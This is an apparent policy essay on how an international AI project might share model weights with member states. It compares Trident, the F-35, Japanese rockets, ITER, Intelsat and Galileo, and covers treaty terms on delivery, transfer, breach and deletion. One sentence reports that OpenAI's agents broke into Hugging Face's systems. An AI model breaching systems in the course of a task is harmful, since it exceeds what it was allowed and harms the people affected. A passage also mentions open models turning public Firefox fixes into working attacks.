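The main objection to the British precedent is that a frontier model now costs too much for most governments to build alone. Writing in 2024, Belfield thought a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4. The data centre would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of power, and the total investment would reach hundreds of billions of dollars, which only the richest companies and states could pay. Belfield added that his argument would be weaker if larger training runs stopped producing better models, or if developers found much more efficient methods.

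A rough comparison with 1946 supports the reply. The uranium plant that Dalton and Cripps opposed would have cost £6–8 million a year, when Britain's national income was around £10 billion. The same share of Britain's economy today, about £3 trillion, would be roughly £2 billion a year, or £10 billion over five years. The whole atomic programme cost more, since the plant was only one part of it. Still, £10 billion would not buy one of the leading computing clusters that the Oxford blueprint forecasts for 2028, and the developer would soon have to replace that cluster.

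A group of countries can bear the cost more easily than one country can. Leicht's $500 billion plan for the EU, Canada and Australia would cost about $125 billion a year, or 0.5% of their combined output of about $25 trillion. Canada alone would have to spend more than 5% of its output, which no Canadian government would do for a single project in peacetime. Countries refused technology today would therefore be more likely to develop their own jointly, as Europe did with the Ariane rocket, than alone, as Britain did with its atomic bomb.

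Leicht doubts that governments would spend the money, and the joint laboratory that seven European states announced in December 2026 has less than 1% of that sum for its first phase. They announced it within six months of the American cut-off in June, but the timing does not prove that the cut-off prompted them. For now it is a research laboratory that might grow into a rival, much as early French rockets preceded Ariane.

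The cost argument also depends on a refused member trying to match the frontier. The member could instead fine-tune a model with published weights, a cheap option that Britain did not have in 1946. The resulting model might be months or years behind the project's, but it could be good enough for ministries and the armed forces. The project would then have withheld its weights without gaining any say over the model the member used.

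## How much independence shared missiles, aircraft and rockets gave

A member that holds the weights can run the model without asking anyone, but it may still need its partners for chips, repairs and newer versions. Britain, Japan and the countries that fly the F-35 fighter have held advanced American equipment on similar terms. The supplier kept back something different in each case, and the holders gained different amounts of independence.

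### Firing Trident and keeping it in service

Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on four submarines armed with American Trident II D5 missiles. Under a 1963 agreement, amended for Trident in 1982, it buys title to an agreed number of missiles from a stock it shares with the United States. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Trident Missiles* (2026), the missiles are maintained at a US submarine base in Kings Bay, Georgia.

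Sources disagree about whether Britain owns the missiles. SIPRI's *The United Kingdom* describes them as leased from a pool of 58, and the disarmament campaign CND (2026) agrees. But the minister Alan Clark told Parliament that Britain was "purchasing them outright" (Hansard, 1990). The government signed the contract, so its account is probably better. The difference is small in practice, because either way Britain has a claim to a number of missiles and has to send them back for servicing.

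The British government argues that its nuclear deterrent is independent because Britain controls firing. The UK Government's *The Future of the UK's Strategic Nuclear Deterrent* (2006) says that only the prime minister can authorise a launch and that the order is sent using British codes and equipment. The submarines can operate without the American GPS satellites, and the missile does not use them. The UK Defence Journal quotes an official reply that the US government cannot prevent, veto or forbid British use.

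Critics point to the American support Britain needs before it can launch a missile. Chatham House's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) notes that the missiles return to the United States every few years for maintenance by their manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Britain designs its own warheads but buys the aeroshells, the casings that protect them on re-entry, from the United States. CND adds that an American company supplies the fire control systems.

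Both sides can be right because they can mean different kinds of independence. In 2006 the House of Commons Defence Committee distinguished independence of operation, which Britain had chosen, from independence of acquisition, which France had chosen at a much higher cost. The British government still defends its choice partly on price. In the Ministry of Defence's *France* (2026), a minister answered that buying the missiles from the United States makes the deterrent significantly cheaper.

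Nobody knows how long Britain's nuclear force would last without American help. BASIC's *UK’s nuclear deterrent entirely dependent on the US* cites a journalist who read a 2014 cross-party report as saying the force would last months at best. A missile serviced just before a break might last longer, since servicing visits are years apart, but a complete break would also stop the supply of spare parts and technical advice. In 2024 the two governments extended the underlying defence agreement indefinitely and made it difficult to terminate. Chatham House still sees a risk that Washington could ignore the agreement, or threaten to. According to Forces News, a former head of the Royal Navy wants the British government to plan for losing American support.

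Britain's payments therefore bought a force that it can use at once but probably can't sustain alone. That may be enough for deterrence, because an attacker has to worry about what Britain could do immediately. A government that runs its tax office on an AI model needs the model every working day for years, so sustaining it matters more. However, a member would never have to send its weights back for servicing, as Britain does with its missiles.

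### What partners paid for in the F-35

The United States developed the F-35 with eight partner countries, grouped into tiers by how much they paid. Britain, the only top-tier partner, contributed about $2 billion to development. Italy contributed about $1 billion and the Netherlands about $800 million. Turkey, Canada, Australia, Norway and Denmark each contributed roughly $110 million to $175 million. Partners in higher tiers had more influence over the design, and companies in all the partner countries could compete to make parts.

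Britain also wanted the F-35's source code, the readable form of its software, so that it could change the aircraft without American help. In March 2006 the procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told a US Senate committee that Britain could not buy the F-35 without the technology to operate it independently. In May President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced that Britain would be able to use, maintain and upgrade its aircraft as a sovereign operator, and in December Drayson signed Britain up to the next phase of the programme.

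In November 2009 a Pentagon official told Reuters that no partner, including Britain, would receive the F-35's source code, and that the United States would write and distribute the upgrades. Partners do have a say over the mission data, the files that help the aircraft recognise foreign radars and other threats. British and Australian staff prepare theirs in a shared laboratory, but it is on an American air base in Florida. A member that could fine-tune the project's model only on the project's machines would be in a similar position.

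Israel got better terms without being a partner. It ordered the aircraft in 2010, paying largely with American military aid, and got permission to add its own electronic warfare and communications systems. It also does heavy maintenance at home. Israel had contributed far less to development than Britain, so its terms must have come from its relationship with Washington and its own defence industry.

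Israel still depends on a shared supply of F-35 parts. This helped Israel in September 2024, when Britain suspended some arms exports to it but exempted F-35 components sent to the common pool. The British government argued that it could not withhold the parts from Israel without disrupting the whole fleet. A common pool can thus protect a member from a smaller supplier, but much less from the country that manages the pool.

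Turkey's experience is the most discouraging for a paying partner. It joined the F-35 programme in 2002, planned to buy 100 aircraft, made hundreds of different parts, and by its own account had paid about $1.4 billion. It formally received its first aircraft in Texas in June 2018, but the aircraft stayed in the United States while Turkish pilots trained. In July 2019, Turkey took delivery of a Russian air defence system, the S-400. Within a week, the United States announced that it was removing Turkey from the programme, saying Russia could use the system to learn about the F-35's capabilities.

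The F-35s built for Turkey never went there, and the US Air Force later bought some of them. American officials put the cost of replacing Turkish suppliers at more than $500 million, and some Turkish factories went on delivering parts after the expulsion. Turkey's role in production made its removal slower and more expensive but did not prevent it. The case shows that formal ownership is worth little while the supplier has the goods, though not that the United States would expel a member on a whim, since the other partners had a real security concern. A member that owned a set of weights held in the host country's data centre could be denied them in the same way.

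Turkey could have flown the aircraft for a while if they had already been in the country. In March 2025, amid European worries about American reliability, the F-35 programme office denied that the aircraft had a kill switch. Even without one, the United States could ground a fleet slowly by withholding parts and software.

### Japan's licensed rockets

Japan accepted tight restrictions on its use of American rocket technology and eventually built a large rocket without it. In July 1969 the two governments exchanged notes that let American companies supply unclassified technology up to the level of the Thor-Delta launcher. Japan promised to use it only for peaceful purposes and not to pass it to third countries without American consent. Any communications satellites Japan launched had to comply with the Intelsat agreements.

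The first result was the N-I, which flew in September 1975. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries built the first stage under licence. Some sensitive equipment in this family of rockets, particularly for guidance, came as sealed units that Japanese engineers could install but not open. The N-I could put only about 130 kilograms into geostationary orbit, where most communications satellites operate. Its successor, the N-II, could carry about 350 kilograms there.

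Japanese engineers then replaced the American parts a few at a time. The H-I of 1986 still had a licensed first stage, but its guidance system and liquid-hydrogen second stage were Japanese. The H-II, first launched in February 1994, used only Japanese technology and could lift about two tonnes to the same orbit. With it, Japan could launch satellites for foreign customers without US permission.

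Japan took almost 25 years to reach independence, and its H-II rocket was a commercial disappointment. A launch cost about twice as much as a competitor's, and two of the rocket's seven flights failed. Europe had reached independence faster with Ariane, helped by France's earlier experience.

The American licence only partly explains Japan's success with the H-II. In February 1970 researchers at the University of Tokyo put a satellite into orbit with a small solid-fuel rocket of their own, so Japan had capable engineers from the start. The licence gave Japanese engineers practice in building, testing and launching large liquid-fuel rockets while the Japanese versions were still being designed.

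An AI partner that wanted to follow Japan would have to negotiate for a share of the development work as well as for the weights. Mitsubishi received drawings and manufactured from them, whereas finished weights contain no record of how they were trained. A member that only ran the model would learn to operate data centres and serve millions of users. To replace the foreign parts one by one, its engineers would also need to prepare training data, write training software and help with real training runs. Other members might see this involvement as the slow spread of technology they had hoped to avoid, even if the treaty kept every copy of the weights secure.

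### What a copy needs after a cut-off

A cut-off member would have little trouble getting enough electricity. On the lower of the earlier estimates, serving 50 million people takes about 7,700 chips. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the total is about 11 megawatts. Leicht estimates that a coalition trying to reach the frontier would need 5–6 gigawatts, around 500 times as much.

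The member would run short of chips slowly. Suppose 6% of them fail each year and it cannot buy replacements. After one year it would have about 7,240 left, and could cover the loss by giving slightly slower answers at busy times. After five years it would have lost more than a quarter of them. It also could not run a larger model. Buying chips elsewhere would be hard, since Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment.

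Engineers could be scarcer than chips in the first weeks of an emergency. If a member has always used the project's remote service and kept its copy in a vault, nobody in the country will have run the model for real users. The member would do better to run some of its public services on the copy from the beginning, as a navy sends its submarines on patrol. This costs more than keeping the copy in reserve, but it reveals problems such as missing passwords and faulty cables before an emergency.

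The copy also needs security updates for the software around it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a model with published weights, had turned Firefox fixes visible in the public code into working attacks before users received the update. The attacks covered six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each. A cut-off member could install public fixes quickly, but it would have to find and repair flaws in the project's private software by itself.

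### How quickly a copy falls behind

The weights stay the same while other developers' models improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023. The second-longest lead lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

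A newly delivered copy will therefore rarely be the world's best model for long, even if relations between the members are excellent. For a member considering a cut-off, how soon it could download an equally good model matters more. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that since January the best open models, those with published weights, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

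If the project's model is about as good as the best closed models, published models will catch up with each version roughly four months after its release. Suppose the project delivers a new version every six months, as soon as it is ready, and the cut-off comes at a random moment. The copy would then stay ahead of published models for an average of 40 days, and in one case out of three it would already be behind.

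This weakens the case for delivering national copies nine months late to limit what a thief could gain. If published models trail the frontier by four months, members would receive a model worse than one they could download for free. Late delivery makes sense only if the project is much further ahead of published models than today's companies are, or if members have reason not to trust those models.

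They might have such reasons. The open models with the highest scores in Epoch's data come from Chinese companies, and a defence ministry may refuse to use them for fear of hidden behaviour. Developers could also stop publishing their best weights, or governments could forbid it. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by anywhere from four to 14 months since 2023. If the project kept a 12-month lead over every open model, the copy in the example would stay ahead for nine months on average instead of 40 days.

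### A year without deliveries

Past models give a rough idea of what a year's cut-off would cost. Suppose a member received a model as good as OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and then got nothing more for a year. These are Epoch AI's scores for its copy and for leading models available at each date:

| End of month | Member's copy | Leading open model | Leading closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 147.3 | 145.8 (Qwen3-235B) | 150.0 (GPT-5) |
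| January 2026 | 147.3 | 148.2 (Kimi K2.5) | 154.2 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| April 2026 | 147.3 | 151.6 (Kimi K2.6) | 159.4 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |

After a year the copy is 12 points behind. Epoch describes an eight-point gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The member could recover about a third of the loss by switching to Kimi K2.6. The switch might gain less, because the scores are uncertain and the ranges for o3 and Kimi K2.6 overlap. The ranges for o3 and GPT-5.5 Pro do not overlap.

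The copy would have been most useful in the first months after the cut-off, when the member's hospitals and offices could have kept using a familiar model while officials tested alternatives. Like a power company's stored fuel, it would have helped for a while but would not have given the member lasting independence.

### Work that can wait and work that cannot

A year-old model is good enough for work whose standard stays the same. A model that can sort letters to the tax office, translate forms or summarise medical notes on the day of a cut-off can still do so a year later. It won't know about new laws, but staff can supply the text with each question or fine-tune the model on it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts it as an advantage that a provider cannot change or withdraw a model that users run themselves. This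 may suit a ministry that has spent months testing one version.

In cyber defence, how capable a member's copy needs to be depends on which models attackers have. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's cyber index put the gap at six to seven months in October, but it uses different tests, so the later figure does not mean that the gap has widened again. On either estimate, a member with a year-old copy could face criminals whose freely downloaded model was better at hacking than the member's model was at defence.

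A member that had been cut off could match the criminals by downloading the same open model, but it could not match a state that had the newest closed model. US government evaluators at CAISI judged GLM-5.2, probably the best open model for cyber work at its release, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Capabilities also sometimes jump suddenly, which averages don't show. AISI measured some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, so a member cut off that March would have lost much more than one cut off after those releases.

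Defenders do not always need the strongest model. Hugging Face, which hosts published models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Defenders know their own networks, and they benefit when others find flaws. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 large organisations in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. A cut-off country would still receive the fixes for common commercial software. It would most miss the latest model for checking programs that its own tax office or army had written, because nobody abroad would check those.

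Some economic work falls between these cases. A court can wait an extra year for a better translator without much harm, but a software company with foreign rivals may lose customers within months. The damage could last longest in AI research, if each model helps its developers build the next and the cut-off member falls further behind with every generation.

The value of a copy depends on whether "fast-followers are enough", which Leicht treats as an open question. If they are, a member can usually manage with published models and has less need of the project's weights. If only the newest systems count, a copy will protect the member for a few months at most. The case for a copy is strongest if the project is well ahead of everything published and the member needs the model mainly for work in which the member has no competitors.

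## Treaty terms on release, onward transfer and withdrawal

The founders of a joint project would have to agree on who gets the weights years before they knew what the model could do or how far behind it published models would be. The project can enforce the treaty's conditions by withholding a copy, but after delivering one it can mostly just impose penalties. Governments have already negotiated terms of this kind for a fusion reactor, a satellite network and a space station.

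### Three bargains over shared knowledge

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, belongs to an organisation whose members are Euratom, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) gives the organisation ownership of what its staff invent, but requires it to license the inventions to every member for fusion research, free of charge and irrevocably. Members can extend the licence to laboratories and companies on their own territory. Commercial use requires a separate licence, on terms no worse than those offered to outsiders.

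A member that invents something while making parts for the reactor owns the invention but must grant the other members similar licences. For trade secrets that a manufacturer already had, the member only has to do its best to license them to the others' research programmes at commercial rates, or to supply the finished component.

The members gave up little by agreeing to these terms. Nobody was selling fusion power when they signed, so free research licences took away no existing business. A member that wanted its own reactor would still have to spend years and billions of euros building one.

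Intelsat changed its terms as it grew. Under the 1964 agreement, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the national bodies and companies that invested in the network jointly owned its satellites in proportion to what each had paid. Forethought lists free access to all inventions and technical data among the investors' benefits. The permanent terms, in the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), gave Intelsat ownership of the satellites but left inventions with the contractors that made them. Members could use the inventions free of charge in the Intelsat system and its ground stations, but had to agree fair terms with the owner for any other use.

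This suited a commercial service. Members could use telephone and television links without knowing how to build a satellite, and manufacturers had more reason to bid for contracts if they could sell the same inventions elsewhere.

The space station's partners shared the least. Canada, Japan, Russia, the United States and member states of the European Space Agency (ESA) concluded their agreement in January 1998, and the Canadian government publishes it as a schedule to a law. Each partner owns the parts of the station it supplies. According to *Article 19 Exchange of Data and Goods*, a page from Japan's space agency (JAXA), partners normally place no restrictions on the data they exchange to connect those parts and run them safely. A partner can mark detailed designs, manufacturing data and software as protected. The recipient may use them only for its own duties on the station and needs written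 permission to pass them on. Partners transfer classified items only if both sides agree.

These rules suited a machine that the partners built in separate pieces. Japanese engineers needed to know the dimensions and voltages of an American module, but not how to manufacture it. The partners also had rockets and other technology with military uses that they did not want to give away.

Forethought's plan for AI resembles ITER on ownership, since the organisation would own the models even though companies developed them. On access, it is closer to the space station, because an API lets members use a model without seeing the weights, much as a standard connector joins two modules. If negotiators copied ITER's licences instead, they would also have to promise delivery of the weights and the software that runs them, because a government with permission to use the weights still can't use them without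 a copy.

### When a member would get its copy

MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought requires two-thirds of the votes to decide "when to release the weights of a model", but it does not define "release". If the word covers only publication, giving a copy to one government is an ordinary decision that needs a simple majority. The United States, with 52% of the votes, could then approve a copy for itself and deny copies to all other members. A treaty could prevent this by treating delivery to any government, including the host, as a release.

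An automatic right to the weights on joining would give members the most certainty, but it would also attract governments that wanted only the weights. Forethought's draft invites any country, including China, to buy a share, so an automatic right would let a country obtain the weights by buying equity. Intelsat let members leave on three months' notice, and under the same rule a new member of an AI project might collect its copy and leave. ITER members cannot give notice in the first ten years. An AI treaty could make the right depend on several years of contributions and a passed security inspection. Even with these conditions, the treaty would commit members to delivering future models that nobody had tested.

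If members vote on whether to deliver each model, they can look at the test results first. But a government that has fallen out with its partners would need a copy most and be least likely to win the vote. Members could also trade their votes for concessions on fishing rights or tariffs. To make refusals rarer, the treaty could require delivery unless two-thirds of the votes are against it. The United States could then no longer block a delivery alone. More cautious members would object, because the project cannot undo a mistaken delivery.

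Delivery could also wait until a newer model replaces the one members are to receive. This limits what a thief could gain and needs no vote, but the treaty has to define replacement carefully, or the project could postpone delivery indefinitely by calling each new model a test version. A fixed deadline, such as 12 months after the model enters service, would prevent that. Negotiators would probably exclude any model that could help with a biological weapon, however old it was. If published models stay about four months behind, a copy delivered after a year would be of little use.

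The three rules can be combined by giving members an automatic right to replaced models that pass an agreed safety test, and a vote on anything newer. A loyal member would then always have an older model to fall back on, and the newest model would leave the project only if most members agreed to release it.

A member that loses its service might need a copy at once, and ordinary dispute procedures are too slow for that. Under ITER's rules, mediation must start within 30 days of a request and finish within another 60, and arbitration follows only if both sides agree. The June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models lasted about 19 days, less than the time ITER allows for mediation to start. Intelsat made arbitration compulsory for legal disputes between members, which is a better starting point. An AI treaty could appoint arbitrators in advance, give them a week to decide whether a cut-off was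 wrongful, and require the holders of key shares to unlock a reserve copy if it was.

### Export law can override the promise

The ITER and space station agreements require members to share technology, but not in breach of their own laws, including export law, and a government can change those laws after signing. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes the result for NASA, which exported under licences even though the station agreements obliged it to hand over the technology that the programme needed. Members of Congress worried that the safeguards were too weak.

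American policy on weights has changed quickly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered some models trained abroad on advanced American chips, so a project could not have avoided it simply by training in Europe. The rule set looser requirements for 18 close allies, including all eight of America's partners in Forethought's plan but not Poland or Luxembourg, two of the seven states behind the European AI laboratory.

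In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. In June 2026, it briefly restricted Anthropic's two newest models under a 2018 law that it could use again.

A treaty that copied the export clause from ITER or the space station would therefore give members a right to the weights only as long as the host government agreed. Partners would instead want a clause in which the host licenses every scheduled delivery before they pay for the first data centre. In the United States, Congress would have to write that licence into law to make it reasonably secure, and a later Congress could still repeal it. American courts follow a newer act of Congress over an older treaty, although the United States would still be breaking its promise to the other members. The McMahon Act had a similar effect on the wartime promises to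 Britain, which Congress had never approved.

Dutch or Japanese officials could also use export law to withhold chipmaking equipment that their governments had promised to the project, citing the same exception.

### Rules for a copy in use

ITER's members may use what they receive "solely for peaceful purposes". In an AI treaty, those words would rule out the defence ministries that have the strongest reasons to want a copy, and governments could argue for years over whether a cyber-defence tool is peaceful. It would be clearer to list forbidden acts, such as designing biological weapons, attacking another member's networks or training a rival frontier model. Inspectors could check for some of these, at least outside classified sites.

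The rules would also have to cover models derived from the original. ITER's definition of improvements includes derivative works, and an AI treaty could define a derived model as one that a member has fine-tuned from the project's weights or trained mainly on the original model's outputs. A government could not then claim that a smaller model trained on those outputs was entirely its own. The smaller model's origin would be hard to prove, but the definition would entitle inspectors to ask for the training records.

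The treaty could require a member that fine-tunes its copy to run agreed safety tests on the altered model before anyone uses it. It should also set a deadline, perhaps seven days, for members to install new safeguards, because the project could not update their copies itself.

Onward transfer needs the most exact wording. The ITER agreement lets members extend their research licences to domestic institutions, and a similar rule for weights would add dozens of holders. Requiring written permission, as the space station agreement does, would be safer, but that agreement also lets the recipient's contractors and subcontractors use protected data. Most governments would hire a company to run the model, so an AI treaty should name the permitted operators instead of leaving that choice to each member.

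The station agreement also treats a transfer to ESA as a transfer to all the European partner states and ESA's station contractors, unless the sender specifies otherwise. AI negotiators should be wary of a similar rule. Forethought's draft invites the EU to join as a member, and under such a rule one delivery to the EU could entitle 27 governments to the weights.

The project could discourage secret transfers by giving each member a slightly different copy. Tiny changes to many of the weights need not affect the model's answers, and if a copy turned up elsewhere, the pattern of changes might show which member's copy had leaked. Further training could blur the pattern, and the government responsible could say its copy was stolen, so the pattern would help an investigation but probably not settle it.

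Rocket launches offer a precedent for inspection. Under an agreement published by the UK government (2020), Britain must ensure that people authorised by the US government can monitor and inspect American launch technology on British soil without interruption, and can control who gets near it. Resident inspectors with the same powers could guard the room that holds a supervised copy. But Britain accepted these terms for launch activities, and a government would find them harder to accept in a building where its intelligence officers work every day.

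### Breach and a change of government

If an investor in Intelsat's network broke the rules, the organisation notified it and gave it three months to remedy the breach. The board could then suspend the investor's rights and recommend its removal, and the other investors decided whether to remove it. A suspended investor kept all its obligations. A member state could also lose its membership if the assembly of states found that it had broken the treaty.

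That procedure is fair to the accused but gives a government three months to misuse a model. In an AI project, the inspectors could suspend new versions and chip deliveries immediately, and the members could review the decision within days. Governments can move that fast, as the United States did when it removed Turkey from the F-35 programme. The treaty should also bar a member accused of a breach, including the host, from voting on it. Forethought's draft requires a two-thirds majority for enforcement, so the United States, as host, could veto any action against itself.

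Rules for a change of government are harder to write, because the member may not have breached the treaty. A treaty binds the state, so new leaders inherit the copy and the duties attached to it. Partners might want to suspend a government they distrust, but no member would sign a clause that let foreigners punish its voters for an election result. Members might accept a narrower trigger, such as a coup. The African Union suspends governments that take power that way, and an AI treaty could likewise stop deliveries to them and let their supervised copies expire. An elected leader who gradually dismantled the courts would not trigger the clause. If the state already held a full copy, the clause could only stop it from receiving new versions.

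### Britain's exit from Galileo

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, broadcasts an open signal for anyone and an encrypted one for governments, the Public Regulated Service, which is harder to jam or fake. Britain helped develop the system, British companies built important parts of the satellites, and the British government put its contribution at about £1.2 billion. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the European Commission insisted that a non-member could not keep a member's access to the secure signal or keep working on its most sensitive parts.

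In late 2018 Prime Minister Theresa May announced that Britain's armed forces would not use Galileo. Her government paid for a study of a British alternative, which ministers abandoned in 2020. Britain lost its rights to the secure service when the post-Brexit transition ended at the end of that year, before the service was fully operational, but British phones still use the open signal.

Receivers need current keys to decode the secure signal, so the EU could exclude Britain, despite its large contribution, without recovering anything from British territory. Britain chose to leave and, as a member, had helped make the rules on outsiders' access, so the case doesn't show that the EU treats its partners arbitrarily. A project that kept its model weights in central custody could also end a departing member's access without having to retrieve a copy. If Britain had instead received a full copy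 of a model's weights, it could have kept using them in 2021.

### Why nobody can prove deletion

A treaty can require a departing member to delete its copy of the weights, but no test can confirm that it has. The project could ask the government for the billionth number in the weights, and a correct answer would show that it can still read the file. But a government that has kept the file can answer wrongly and pretend it no longer has it.

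Inspectors can come close to proving that a single drive holds no copy of the weights by filling it with random data and asking for all of it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a two-terabyte drive that returns two terabytes of it has no room left for the weights. This works only if the drive has no hidden capacity and no connection to another drive, and it cannot rule out a copy in a different building. Searching every computer in the country would not rule out a copy either, because an encrypted copy looks like random data.

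Older agreements had a milder form of this problem. A satellite launch agreement between the United States and China obliged China to help return equipment and technical data if the United States revoked the export licences. The United States could count the returned equipment but could not tell whether anyone had photocopied the data.

A duty to delete would also fall mainly on honest governments, since a member could keep the model by lying about having deleted it. The three earlier agreements do not depend on deletion. ITER's licences continue after a member withdraws, and Intelsat's members kept the rights they had acquired. The space station's partners remain bound, after they leave, to protect what they received.

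An AI treaty could combine these approaches and let a departing member keep its last version of the weights if it continued to follow the rules and admit inspectors. It could then also keep buying the advanced chips that Forethought's draft reserves for members. These terms would give it a practical reason to cooperate, and refusing to admit inspectors would be a visible breach. They would work much better for a country that left for financial reasons than for one that left to build weapons.

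The treaty should also keep former members bound to arbitration, because an AI project would most need a ruling when a dispute arises after a state has left. In such cases, Intelsat could go to arbitration only if the former member agreed. Forethought's draft does not yet have a clause on withdrawal or deletion.

### If the project itself ends

Under ITER's agreement, when the project ends, the organisation will hand the reactor to France, the host state, along with a fund to dismantle it. France will remain bound by the rules on peaceful use, and the members' licences will stay in force. The agreement also lets every party except the host, Euratom, withdraw after ten years. An AI treaty could likewise forbid the host to withdraw, so that a government that seized the data centres could not claim to be exercising a legal right.

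Intelsat's members had more trouble protecting what they owned together. When they privatised the network in 2001, a company took over the satellites, and a small treaty body, ITSO, remained to protect the members' shared rights to orbital positions and radio frequencies. ITSO (2026) reports that the members have lost several of those positions in the past few years. They amended the treaty to protect the remaining positions if the company gave up its frequencies or went bankrupt. A request to cancel the rights at one more position was submitted four days before the amendment took effect.

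Under Forethought's plan, the models would belong to an organisation that might not last. The draft treaty is an interim arrangement that members would replace within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The draft has no provision for members failing to agree on a successor, in which case the organisation could cease to exist while half of the project's computing remained in the United States.

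The founders could decide in advance that every member gets a copy when the project ends, but members that wanted copies would then have a reason to end it. They could instead require all the weights to be destroyed, but no one could verify this, and it would interrupt every public service that relied on the model. Or they could name a new custodian at the start to take over the weights under the same rules, with enough money to keep the service running while they negotiate.
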